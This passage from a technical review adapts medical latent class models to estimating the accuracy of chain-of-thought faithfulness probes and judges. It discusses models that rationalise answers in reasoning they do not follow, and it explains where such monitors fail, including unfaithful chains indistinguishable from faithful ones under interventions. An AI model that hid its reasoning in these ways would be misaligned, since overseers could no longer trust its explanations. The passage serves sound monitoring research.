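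The Argentine study followed STARD-BLCM and reported its priors fully enough for a reader to check them. For the antibody test's sensitivity, Krolewiecki and colleagues give a prior range of 81% to 88%, with a mean of 84.5%. But the beta parameters they print, 45.7 and 15.1, have a mean of 75%. The final estimate was 77%, which is close to the mean of the printed parameters and outside the stated range. Either the range or the parameters must be wrong. They also report that changing the priors by 10% made no substantial difference, which is some reassurance, though the gap between the two prior means is slightly larger than 10%.

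Hemati, Meletis and colleagues (2022) used the checklist in *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of a bowel infection in 73 sheep and 54 goats. Their four tests gave them more than enough free counts in theory, but many of the patterns never occurred in so few animals, and flat priors gave unstable results. They had to add prior information about the specificities. An evaluator with a few dozen explanations and several probes could expect the same problem.

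Hemati and colleagues also had to define their hidden class. Two of their tests detect antibodies in the blood, and the other two detect the bacterium or its DNA in faeces. They counted an animal as infected if it had carried the bacterium long enough to produce both antibodies and detectable shedding. An animal in the first weeks of infection might meet neither condition and so count as uninfected.

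Pepe and Janes object to latent class analysis partly because it reports how accurately a test detects a condition that nobody has defined clinically, so it isn't clear what the accuracy figures refer to. A written definition like Hemati and colleagues' partly answers this objection, but it doesn't constrain the model, because the likelihood contains no description of infection or of faithfulness. The model's hidden class is whatever best accounts for the agreement among the tests. If three probes all respond to the length of a chain of thought, the model will estimate how accurately each probe detects long chains.

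## When tests share errors: conditional dependence

The worked latent class examples so far assumed conditional independence. Medical tests often violate this assumption, and a model that ignores the violation can fit the data perfectly while misestimating every error rate.

### Why medical tests make the same mistakes

Two tests may share errors because they detect similar things. In one often reanalysed set of HIV results, two of the four tests looked for antibodies to two structural proteins of the virus. Antibody responses to these proteins are closely related, so a patient whose antibodies are missed by one test is more likely to be missed by the other. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) give this as a plausible reason for the dependence earlier researchers found in the data.

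Disease severity can also lead tests that work differently to make the same errors. One test for schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm infection, is to check stool for eggs under a microscope, which tends to miss light infections. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Latent Class Analysis* that if several tests tend to miss early or mild cases, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

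Tests can also give false positives for the same people without the disease. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that a parasite other than the one being tested for may turn several tests positive at once.

Occasionally the dependence is negative. Tuberculosis is easier to diagnose by culture in children with many bacteria, but researchers think these children may be less likely to react to the skin test. If so, the two tests would tend to miss different children.

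Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, calculated the strength of dependence between tests in two published comparisons. For two toxoplasmosis tests in pigs, the correlation was 0.33 among infected animals and 0.49 among uninfected ones. For stool and antibody tests for *Strongyloides* in Cambodian refugees, which Joseph and colleagues had modelled as independent, it was 0.18 among infected people and 0.17 among uninfected ones.

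### What shared errors do to the estimates

Suppose probes A and B from the running example have the same error rates as before but share some errors. The covariance between their verdicts is 0.05 among unfaithful explanations and 0.05 among faithful ones. Both probes therefore flag 61% of unfaithful explanations, where independence would give 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Both miss 11% instead of 6%, and both raise a false alarm on 7% of faithful explanations instead of 2%. The corresponding correlations are 0.27 and 0.42, similar to those for the pig tests. Probe C still errs independently of the other two.

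With 10,000 explanations, 3,000 of them unfaithful, the three probes produce these totals:

| A | B | C | Total | Truly unfaithful | Unfaithful according to the independence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | flags | 1,147 | 96% | over 99% |
| flags | flags | passes | 1,173 | 62% | 99% |
| flags | passes | flags | 363 | 94% | 98% |
| flags | passes | passes | 417 | 55% | 87% |
| passes | flags | flags | 253 | 64% | 57% |
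| passes | flags | passes | 927 | 12% | 16% |
| passes | passes | flags | 737 | 27% | 6% |
| passes | passes | passes | 4,983 | 3% | 1% |

Applying the three-test formulas to the totals gives estimates that reproduce all eight totals exactly, but with only three tests, this fit is not evidence that the estimates are correct. The third column of the next table lists these estimates, and the last column shows what the same formulas give if A and B share errors only among unfaithful explanations.

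| | True value | Estimate, errors shared in both groups | Estimate, errors shared only among unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 34% | 26% |
| Probe A, sensitivity | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| Probe A, specificity | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Probe B, sensitivity | 70% | 76% | 77% |
| Probe B, specificity | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Probe C, sensitivity | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Probe C, specificity | 90% | 88% | 87% |

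When the probes share errors in both groups, A and B look better than they are and C looks worse. The independence model allows only one reason for two probes to agree more often than chance, which is that both respond to the hidden status. The shared errors raise the covariance between A and B from 0.0735 to 0.1235, and the model takes the increase as evidence of accuracy. In the formulas

J_A² = c_AB·c_AC / (v·c_BC)

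J_C² = c_AC·c_BC / (v·c_AB)

the covariance between A and B is in the numerator for A, and likewise for B, but in the denominator for C. When A and B are wrong together and C is right, the model is likely to count the disagreement against C.

The estimated ratio of A's Youden index to B's is still 1.4, because it depends only on how each of them varies with C. But B and C, which both have a true J of 0.50, now have estimates of 0.63 and 0.37. An evaluator who had to drop one probe would drop C, even though it is the only one that doesn't share errors with another.

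The estimated prevalence rises towards 50% because the third moment, T, stays at 0.0147 while the product of the covariances grows. This makes the hidden status seem less skewed than it is.

The last column would arise if one in eight unfaithful explanations, or 375 of the 3,000, were hard for A and B, meaning that A and B flag them no more often than they flag faithful ones. If A flags 90% of the other 2,625 and B flags 77%, the covariance is 0.05. The model puts the 375 hard explanations in the faithful class because A and B can't distinguish them from faithful ones. Its sensitivities for A and B are therefore correct for the 2,625 easier explanations, but not for all 3,000. C still flags 60% of the hard explanations, and the model counts these 225 correct flags as false alarms.

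### Adding dependence to the model

Statisticians have three main ways to model tests that share errors. Keddie and colleagues trace the first, covariance terms, to Vacek (1985) and the second, random effects, to Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996). Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) showed how to fit both kinds of model with Bayesian methods.

A covariance term shifts probability from disagreement to agreement. Among unfaithful explanations,

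P(both flag) = Se_A·Se_B + cov

P(only A flags) = Se_A(1 − Se_B) − cov

P(only B flags) = (1 − Se_A)Se_B − cov

P(neither flags) = (1 − Se_A)(1 − Se_B) + cov

A second covariance does the same among faithful explanations. A positive covariance can't exceed min(Se_A, Se_B) − Se_A·Se_B, which is 0.14 here, because a larger value would make one of the probabilities negative. With more than two dependent tests, the limits rarely have a simple formula. Some programs discard any draw that violates these limits, which can distort the priors.

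A random effect gives every case its own hidden level of difficulty, z, which follows a standard normal distribution. For a case with true status d, the probability that test k flags it is

P(test k flags | d, z) = Φ(a_kd + b_kd·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a_kd sets the test's general tendency to flag cases of that status, and b_kd sets how much the difficulty matters. If every b is zero, the tests are conditionally independent. Otherwise the sensitivity is an average over easy and hard cases, Φ(a / √(1 + b²)), with a and b taken from the positive class. This form suits a disease that varies in severity. But a single random effect can't describe two separate pairs of tests that share errors for unrelated reasons, as in visceral leishmaniasis, where two tests depend on the patient's antibodies and two others on the amount of parasite.

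Log-linear models work with the logarithm of each pattern's relative frequency within a class:

log μ(y | d) = Σ λ_k·y_k + Σ λ_jk·y_j·y_k

where y is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, and the second sum runs over pairs of tests. Dividing each μ by the total for its class turns it into a probability, so no limits are necessary. The pair term λ_jk is the logarithm of an odds ratio and is zero for independent tests. For A and B, the odds ratio is (0.61 × 0.11) / (0.19 × 0.09), or about 3.9, among unfaithful explanations and about 13.8 among faithful ones. The single-test terms no longer translate directly into sensitivities, so the analyst has to add up the probabilities of all patterns in which a test flags.

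Log-linear models are also quick to fit. On one simulated dataset of 2,000 patients, Okkaoglu and colleagues' log-linear model took 1.3 seconds, a covariance model about 4 seconds and a random-effects model 51 minutes.

All three methods add unknowns without adding data. The table compares the number of unknowns with the number of free counts in a single population:

| Tests | Free counts | Independence | One dependent pair | Random effect with a separate b for each test | All pairs dependent |
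|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 15 | 25 | 43 |

The last three columns allow dependence in both classes. A random effect with a single b per class adds only two unknowns to the independence model, but it assumes that difficulty affects every test equally. Having enough counts doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

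With three tests, even one dependent pair leaves more unknowns than the data can determine. In the running example, an evaluator who knew that the covariance was 0.05 in both groups could subtract it from 0.1235 and recover every true value with the earlier formulas. An evaluator who assumed 0.025 would get a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% for A, and a prevalence of 32%. Both answers fit the totals perfectly, and so does the answer that assumes no covariance.

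Schoneberg and colleagues tried to get round this with an algorithm that alternates between estimating the error rates with the dependence held fixed and updating the dependence with the error rates held fixed. They tested it on 10,000 simulated animals with three tests, two of which shared many errors. The independence model was off by up to 20 percentage points. The new algorithm came within 8 points if it started from roughly correct values, but it gave wrong answers if it started from poor ones. The likelihood was the same in both cases, so the data could not be used to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, and the starting values in effect acted as an undeclared prior.

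### How large the bias can be

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which shared errors among people with the disease. They varied the error rates, the prevalence, the strength of the dependence and the number of participants to create 504 settings, generated 1,000 datasets for each, and fitted the independence model to every dataset.

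As in the last column of the running example, the model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the two dependent tests and underestimated the prevalence and the other two tests' specificities. The median overestimate was 9 percentage points, but in some datasets the overestimate was about 40. The 95% intervals for the two sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 participants, this fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

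Keddie and colleagues simulated a situation like the Thai melioidosis study, with 500 people, four antibody tests that could share errors, and an independent test resembling culture. When the antibody tests shared errors among infected people, the independence model underestimated the specificity of the culture-like test, and the 95% interval for that specificity contained the true value in only 8% of datasets. The intervals for the antibody tests' sensitivities contained the true values in 80% of datasets.

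Treating the culture-like test as perfect was even worse. It made the antibody tests' specificities look 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and their intervals never contained the true values, whether or not the tests shared errors. Keddie and colleagues therefore consider a latent class model that wrongly assumes independence much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard.

They also recommend allowing for dependence among infected people even when it may not exist. When the tests were independent, doing so reduced precision by no more than 2%. Up to 13% of the models that also allowed for dependence among uninfected people failed to produce a usable result.

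Their advice assumes some idea of which tests might share errors, and Keddie and colleagues gave their models the right grouping. Even the right grouping may not be enough, as a 2026 simulation study by Okkaoglu and colleagues shows. In one of their four medical examples, childhood tuberculosis, they fitted the same model that had generated the data. With five tests and 2,000 patients, it overestimated the sensitivity of culture by 7 percentage points on average and that of a molecular test by almost as much. The bias was much smaller with 5,000 patients. When a disease is uncommon and several tests share errors, 2,000 patients may provide too little information to separate the tests' accuracy from the dependence between them.

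In the HIV example, however, two tests shared errors and the independence model fitted badly, yet its estimates were unbiased. The other two tests had sensitivities above 99%, which probably left little doubt about who was infected.

### Whether the data reveal the problem

Four or more tests give more counts than are needed to estimate the independence model, so an analyst can check whether the model fits the data. Van Smeden and colleagues reviewed 64 studies in *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014). They found that 61% assumed the tests were independent within each of two classes, and 28% reported nothing that would let a reader verify the model's assumptions or performance.

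Common checks for conditional dependence often miss it. In the 2024 simulation, Okkaoglu and colleagues applied three, each of which compares the observed results with the model's predictions. Two are chi-squared statistics, which add up the discrepancies over all patterns of results. The third uses the residual correlation between two tests, which is the observed correlation minus the predicted one. Every dataset violated conditional independence, but the checks detected a problem in only 65% to 74% of them, and in only 42% to 59% of those with 500 participants. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues had already found, in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, that chi-squared checks can have little power in small samples.

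Researchers also use residual correlations to decide which pair of tests needs a dependence term. Here the correlations were usually misleading. They pointed to the pair that shared errors in 12% of datasets and to the two independent tests in 65%. Increasing the sample to 5,000 participants raised these figures to 17% and 80%.

In one setting, for example, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so any two independent tests agreed 82% of the time. Shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The independence model predicted 86% for that pair, but only by overestimating how accurate the two tests were. As a result, it predicted 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, when they actually agreed 82% of the time. The model's largest error was therefore for tests 3 and 4, and an analyst who tried to correct it would add a dependence term for the wrong pair.

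The residual correlations did point to the right pair, tests 1 and 2, in a few settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate. The accurate tests agreed most often and so determined the estimates, which left the errors shared by tests 1 and 2 visible as residual correlation. But in the clearest of these settings, the independence model's estimates were already unbiased, so the analyst had little need for the check.

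Another option is to include a dependence term for every pair of tests and use the data to identify which pairs are dependent. In 2026, Okkaoglu and colleagues tried this with shrinkage priors, which pull each term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. With 2,000 patients, the method always found the dependent pair in the HIV example, but it also reported each of the other pairs as dependent 13% to 17% of the time. It found about half of the true dependences in the leishmaniasis and tuberculosis examples, and only 13% to 15% in the example based on melioidosis, where tests shared errors in both classes.

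The usual chi-squared thresholds are also unreliable when some patterns of results are rare. They assume that the model expects at least about five cases in every pattern, and accurate tests seldom disagree often enough for that. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) had data from 623 patients in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, but 15 of the 32 possible patterns never occurred. In simulations of similar data, checks that should have rejected a correct model 5% of the time did so 0.2% to 11.6% of the time. The researchers instead simulated many datasets from the fitted model and compared the real data's discrepancy from the model with those of the simulated datasets. This corrected the error rate and detected dependence 87% to 95% of the time, but it did not show which tests were responsible.

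### Rival models that fit equally well

Even an analyst who knows that tests share errors has to choose a form for the dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined how much this choice matters. They compared random effects with a finite mixture model, in which some cases are so clear that every test gets them right and the tests err independently on the rest. If a share η of unfaithful explanations is clear in this sense and a probe flags a share w of the others, its sensitivity is

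Se = η + (1 − η)w

For example, with η = 20% and w = 75%, the sensitivity is 80%. In the random-effects model, cases range gradually from easy to hard, while the mixture model has a separate group of obvious cases. Under both models, all tests agree more often than they would if they were conditionally independent.

Koukounari and colleagues summarise this research as showing that the two forms can give substantially different estimates of prevalence and accuracy, and that with ten or fewer tests it is typically very hard to tell from the data which form is right. Few diseases have ten tests, and an analyst with five could publish either set of estimates and show an equally good fit.

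The melioidosis data are a real example. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the 320 Thai patients with random effects for the four antibody tests, and they assumed, as the original researchers had, that culture never gives a false positive:

| Antibody tests share errors among | Culture, sensitivity | ELISA, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (independence) | 61% (53–69%) | 97% (93–100%) |
| Infected patients | 60% (52–69%) | 97% (92–100%) |
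| Uninfected patients | 74% (59–97%) | 88% (72–99%) |
| Both | 67% (57–79%) | 95% (82–100%) |

Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. All five tests were positive in 69 patients. The independence model predicted 49, and the model with dependence in both groups predicted 65. The model with dependence in both groups also predicted new data best, but the other two dependence models did nearly as well. Since 37% of patients had positive cultures, a sensitivity of 60% implies that about 62% had melioidosis, and a sensitivity of 74% implies about 50%. The original conclusion that culture misses many cases holds under every model, but the estimated number of missed cases depends on an assumption that can hardly be tested with these data.

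Models can give similar estimates while all omitting the same dependence between tests. Koukounari and colleagues fitted independence, random-effects and mixture models to two sets of schistosomiasis results. For 220 adults in Ghana, all three fitted well and estimated the prevalence at 15% or 16%. For 258 children in Uganda, the estimates ranged from 47% to 52%. Two of the five Ugandan tests were the same microscope test on stools from consecutive days, which is an obvious reason for them to share errors. None of the three models included a separate dependence term for that pair, so their agreement doesn't show how such a term would change the estimates.

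Koukounari and colleagues then simulated five schistosomiasis tests in 36 scenarios. In the hardest one, with 250 people, a prevalence of 8% and dependence from a random effect, the estimates of a test's sensitivity were on average between 40 percentage points too low and 20 points too high. The random-effects model, which had the correct form, estimated the prevalence at 12% in one dataset and 38% in another. The three models often gave similar estimates in this scenario, even though all of them were wrong. The researchers recommend obtaining a gold-standard result for some of the cases, and found that doing so for 20% of them improved the estimates considerably.

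### Choosing the dependence from knowledge of the tests

The campylobacter study by Asselineau and colleagues shows the method in more favourable conditions. Culture often misses campylobacter, a common bacterial cause of diarrhoea, because the bacteria are fragile and may die before they reach the right growing conditions. The study used results from culture, a DNA test and three tests that use antibodies to detect parts of the bacterium. The three antibody tests had a clear reason to share errors, so one of the models included a random effect for them alone.

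This model fitted better than one that assumed independence and one with a random effect common to all five tests. The overall checks rejected both of those models and narrowly failed to reject this one, but two pairs of tests still showed more dependence than it predicted. Its estimates were 82% for culture's sensitivity and 10.5% for the prevalence, compared with the 9.0% of patients who had positive cultures. Two of the antibody-based tests had sensitivities and specificities above 97%.

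Three of the five tests were very similar, so they might have outweighed the other two in the estimates. The researchers repeated the analysis three times, leaving out a different one of the similar tests each time, and the estimates barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but each repeat included two of the similar tests, so an error shared by all three could still have affected the estimates.

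The fit alone would be weak evidence for the chosen structure, given Albert and Dodd's results, but the researchers also had a biological reason for it, which makes it more credible. Okkaoglu and colleagues (2024) similarly advise against choosing a dependence structure from fit checks alone. Evaluators of model explanations would need a comparable understanding of why their probes fail.

### What the hidden class represents

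Pepe and Janes go further and argue that the latent class estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails, and they caution against using the approach. Their complaint that nobody has defined the hidden condition clinically is also more serious when tests share errors. The hidden class is whatever the tests agree on, which in the running example with 375 hard explanations is only the kind of unfaithfulness that A and B can detect. The estimates describe this narrower property accurately, and the totals don't show that it is the wrong one.

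A dependence model only partly answers the objection. It lets the analyst separate agreement due to the disease from agreement due to other causes, but the analyst has to specify which is which.

Asselineau and colleagues accept that the hidden class can be a "black box" and may correspond to a related condition instead of the intended one. They reply that the method makes sense when the condition is unambiguous and every test has an established connection with it. This is why latent class models are popular for infections. A patient either carries the bacterium or doesn't, and tests can directly target the organism, its proteins or its DNA. They therefore defend the method where outside knowledge fixes the meaning of the hidden class, and concede much of the objection elsewhere.

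Defenders can also point to cases where independence seems to hold. Walter, Riddell and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, studied a gene variant that researchers had linked to cervical cancer. Each woman has one of three genotypes, so the true status is well defined. One laboratory tested DNA from 963 women with four methods, and any two methods disagreed for 5% to 10% of the women. Under the independence model, the estimated rates of correct identification ranged from 84% to 99% across methods and genotypes.

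The researchers then added terms for correlated errors, which generally didn't improve the fit. One pair of methods showed a possible correlation, but there was no prior reason to expect it, and it wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for checking six pairs. They concluded that the independence model was valid for these data. Adding two more methods, which they applied to 144 of the women, barely changed the estimates for the first four.

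This is good evidence that pairs of methods didn't often share mistakes that differed from pair to pair. It can't rule out mistakes common to all four methods, because the laboratory ran every method on copies of a stretch of each woman's DNA. If a sample was contaminated or the copying favoured one version of the gene, all four could agree on the wrong genotype. The hidden class would then be the genotype of the copied DNA, which is nearly always the same as the woman's own.

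## Do faithfulness probes meet the model's assumptions?

No published study appears to have fitted a latent class model to the verdicts of several faithfulness probes. The nearest precedent is *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024), which treats machine-learning classifiers as diagnostic tests and uses Hui and Walter's two-population method to estimate their error rates without labels. If the data come from a single population, it first splits them into two groups by statistical clustering. The groups may differ in prevalence, but the classifiers are not guaranteed to be equally accurate in both.

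*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) examined metrics for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. Nobody had true maps to check the metrics against, so the study used methods from psychological testing to measure their reliability. It tested how well the metrics agree with one another and from image to image, but metrics can be reliable in this sense and still all be wrong.

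We therefore have to use data that researchers collected for other reasons to judge whether a latent class model would work for faithfulness. The model assumes that the probes measure the same property, that their accuracy is the same in every population compared, and that their errors are independent given whether the explanation is actually faithful.

### Do the probes share a target?

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests whether training models to score better on one measure of faithfulness also improves their scores on others. Sun, whose thesis includes this work, concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and that evaluators should report them together. This is some evidence against a shared target, but a model can learn to satisfy one measure without becoming more faithful. Its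 other scores would then stay the same even if every measure had the same target.

Weak correlations, such as the 0.10 to 0.30 that *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* found between measures, are also ambiguous, because inaccurate probes correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. In the running example, probes B and C both detect unfaithfulness and their errors are independent, but their verdicts correlate at only 0.25. Two probes with 50% sensitivity and 80% specificity would correlate at 0.09.

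Measures that point in opposite directions are harder to explain away. One measure in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reversed the judges' ranking of two models, while the paper's entropy and gradient measures matched it. The paper adopted the gradient measures as its main ones. Choosing probes for their agreement with a judge would cause trouble for a latent class model, which would treat that agreement as evidence that the judge and the probes are all accurate.

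### Constant accuracy: a test on Young's counts

Constant accuracy is easier to check because it limits how flag rates can vary across hint types. A classifier's flag rate is (1 − Sp) + p·J. If specificity (Sp) and J are the same for every hint type, and the classifier does better than chance, its flag rate can rise only when the prevalence p rises. Two such classifiers that measure the same property must therefore rank the hint types in the same order.

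Young's pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 don't meet the model's assumptions. Of the five hint types, the pipeline flags sycophancy hints least often, at about 3%, and metadata hints most often, at 40%. Sonnet flags 46% of the sycophancy cases, its second-highest rate, but only 30% of the metadata cases.

Young published the joint verdicts for each hint type, which is all that Hui and Walter's method needs. The following calculation isn't in Young's paper. It treats each pair of hint types as two populations and solves for both classifiers' error rates:

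| Hint types | Pipeline, sensitivity / specificity | Sonnet, sensitivity / specificity | Prevalences, in the order named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, unethical | 36% / 97% | 75% / 99% | 85%, 26% |
| Sycophancy, consistency | 46% / **102%** | 74% / 57% | 10%, 70% |
| Metadata, unethical | 94% / **106%** | 48% / 85% | 46%, 18% |
| Metadata, grader | 85% / **108%** | 48% / 88% | 51%, 30% |
| Consistency, grader | 35% / 93% | 77% / **122%** | 87%, 45% |
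| Grader, unethical | **158%** / **104%** | 52% / 83% | 14%, 10% |
| Sycophancy with metadata, grader or unethical | no solution | no solution | – |
| Consistency with metadata | no solution | no solution | – |

Only one of the ten pairs gives possible values throughout. Four have no solution because the two flag rates move in opposite directions, and the other five each give at least one accuracy above 100% (shown in bold).

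#### Could chance explain the impossible values?

An estimate slightly above 100% may be a true value of 99% plus sampling error, so the estimates above 100% need checking. For sycophancy and consistency, the pipeline's specificity comes out at 102%. Both classifiers flag consistency cases more often, which under the assumptions means that more of those chains are unfaithful. The pipeline's flags should then be at least as trustworthy on consistency cases, and Sonnet should confirm at least as large a share of them. But Sonnet confirms 54 of the pipeline's 56 flags (96%) on sycophancy cases and only 152 of 204 (75%) on consistency cases, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors.

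The same check gives 3.5 standard errors for metadata with unethical hints and 4.5 for consistency with grader hints. Metadata with grader hints is borderline at 2.4, despite its specificity of 108%. The most absurd figure in the table, 158%, is the one that chance alone could most easily produce, because Sonnet flags 22.3% of grader cases and 20.6% of unethical ones, so the formulas divide by a number close to zero.

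These standard errors are probably too small, because they treat all cases as independent even though the same 498 questions recur across 12 models. Chance could explain the three clearest excesses only if this repetition roughly tripled the variance. For the four pairs without a solution, the smallest of the opposing changes is the pipeline's rise from 31% on consistency cases to 40% on metadata cases, a difference of about 3.7 standard errors.

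#### The solution that looks plausible

An evaluator who had data only on consistency and unethical hints would estimate that both classifiers have near-perfect specificity and that Sonnet is the more sensitive. These estimates would look plausible, and nothing in the counts would give reason to doubt them.

The other three hint types provide a check. If the error rates from the plausible pair hold everywhere, the Rogan-Gladen correction should turn the two classifiers' flag rates into the same prevalence:

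| Hint type | Prevalence from the pipeline's flags | Prevalence from Sonnet's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0% | 61% |
| Grader | 49% | 29% |
| Metadata | 110% | 39% |

They don't agree for any of the three. The plausible result was probably an accident of which two hint types the evaluator had.

#### Which assumption failed?

Shared errors could explain the five pairs with impossible accuracies, since Hui and Walter's formulas also assume conditional independence. They can't explain the four pairs without a solution, because each flag rate depends on only one classifier. In those four pairs, unless one of the classifiers does worse than chance, either their accuracy changes with the hint type or they measure different things.

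The counts can't separate these two explanations, and both may describe the same fact. Suppose Young is right that Sonnet checks for dependence on the hint and the pipeline mostly checks for a mention of it. If Sonnet's verdicts were all correct, the pipeline would detect 6% of the unfaithful chains with sycophancy hints, 35% with unethical hints and 67% with metadata hints. Models often name the professor who suggested an answer and then present the answer as their own finding, but they seldom refer to metadata so openly. A classifier that detects mentions consistently would therefore appear inconsistent as a measure of dependence.

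Using models instead of hint types as the populations doesn't solve the problem. Of the 66 pairs among Young's 12 models, 15 have flag rates that move in opposite directions, including the pair of Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Some of these reversals are small enough to be chance, and differences in the models' mixes of hint types may cause others.

### Other evidence that accuracy changes

Young's classifiers are only two probes, and both read text. Mohammad and colleagues tested six detectors of other kinds and found that each became less accurate on unfamiliar material. One, a small neural network trained on how answers respond to edits in the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.85 on chains like its training data. This dropped to 0.61 on other kinds of problem, 0.64 on other models and 0.57 when the language changed between English and Turkish. A detector based on the stability of the model's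 attention dropped from 0.77 to 0.48 in the other language, which is no better than guessing.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) marked multiple-choice answers by comparing them with a judge model's own answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it often made the same mistakes and marked them as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. The paper recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model. The effect may be smaller for faithfulness judges, which usually look for an acknowledgement and don't solve the problem themselves. But a judge that accepts a related model's rationalisation would cause the same bias.

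### Detection depends on whether the answer is right

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* provides the clearest evidence of what probes respond to. It scored several detectors against expert labels on 1,303 chains of thought from four models. According to the labels, 45% of the chains with wrong answers were unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Of the 340 unfaithful chains, 233 (69%) led to a wrong answer.

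As a result, an evaluator could detect unfaithfulness fairly well without reading any explanation, by flagging every wrong answer. This has an AUROC of about 0.70, higher than any of the purpose-built metrics in the study. Only a judge, GPT-4o-mini with a single fixed prompt, did better. The next table shows how three of the detectors performed once the study separated right answers from wrong ones:

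| Detector | All chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Whether each step follows from earlier ones | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

(A separate language model assessed whether the steps followed. The figures for step removal come from the two models for which the benchmark had scores.)

None of the metrics did detectably better than chance on wrong answers, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. The judge was also less accurate on wrong answers. This violates the assumption of constant accuracy, which matters in practice because the same probe will work better on some models than on others if they differ in how often they are right.

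The step-removal metric deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, on the theory that the answer depends on a faithful chain. Scored on that assumption, it did worse than guessing. According to the study, this is because a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again, while a rationalisation built around a fixed answer no longer supports it when a step is removed. If so, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text, and its J as a test for unfaithfulness is negative. A latent class model can handle one such probe if the evaluator knows whether another probe's J is positive or negative, but an evaluator who assumed that every J was positive would misread the results.

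The expert labels may exaggerate the link with correctness, since the annotators could probably tell which answers were wrong, a limitation the study reports. But the study found the same inversion of step removal on a separate set of chains whose labels came from planted hints and whose answers were all correct, so the annotators' judgments can't fully explain the inversion.

#### Would the hidden class be "wrong answer"?

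The hidden class is whatever the tests agree on, so if most probes respond more strongly to wrong answers, the class will be closer to "wrong" than to "unfaithful".

The study's label counts show how misleading this could be. Suppose three probes detect wrong answers exactly as well as probes A, B and C detect unfaithfulness in the running example, and their verdicts depend on nothing else. On the study's 1,303 chains, the model would estimate a prevalence of 39%, which is the share of wrong answers, and would estimate that probe A's counterpart has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. By the expert labels, only 26% of the chains are unfaithful. Probe A's counterpart would flag only 58% of those and pass only 70% of the faithful ones.

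Adding a fourth or fifth probe of this kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. The probes' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, so the model would fit perfectly.

An evaluator who has the right answers can keep correctness from being the hidden class by fitting the model separately to chains with right and wrong answers. But three tests can identify the model only if all three are informative, and on wrong answers the judge was the only detector in the table with a clear signal. On right answers, step removal is informative if an evaluator reverses its verdicts, and so is a related measure of how much the language model's likely answer shifts from step to step. However, these two measures come from similar calculations, so they probably share errors.

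The two classifiers disagreed on Young's data even though this particular confusion can't arise there. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so the answer is wrong in all 10,276 cases.

Other traits could take the place of faithfulness in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to be uncertain about answers with high unfaithfulness scores. For the part of the score that measures dependence on steps outside an answer's logical support, the correlation with uncertainty ranged from 0.48 to 0.88. If several probes share this tendency, the hidden class might be "uncertain answer". Models may rationalise more when they are uncertain, which would make the correlation a finding about unfaithfulness, but we can't determine this from the probes' agreement.

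#### Two kinds of unfaithfulness

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* also trained simple classifiers on the activations of two of the models. Classifiers trained to recognise unfaithful chains among wrong answers did little better than chance among right answers, and vice versa, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57.

The researchers suggest that rationalising a correct answer and giving an unfaithful account of an error are different phenomena inside the model. But the samples are small. One model had only 26 unfaithful chains with correct answers, so the classifiers may instead have had too little data to learn from. If this hypothesis is right, a two-class model is inadequate. It would need at least three classes, one for faithful chains and one for each kind of unfaithful chain.

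### A blind spot that more probes don't remove

Mohammad and colleagues' theorem about interventions applies to combinations of probes as well as to single ones. Their proof is that if a detector's score is a function g of the responses R to a set of interventions, and a faithful mechanism and an unfaithful one produce the same R, both get the score g(R).

A latent class model fitted to five probes of this kind is only a more elaborate g. If some unfaithful chains respond to every edit, deletion and planted mistake exactly as faithful ones would, the latent class model will count them as faithful, as it did with the explanations that were hard for probes A and B. The theorem doesn't establish whether such chains exist in practice or how common they are. It implies that an evaluator can't find out by running more probes on the same interventions, and must either use a new intervention or examine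 the language model's internals.

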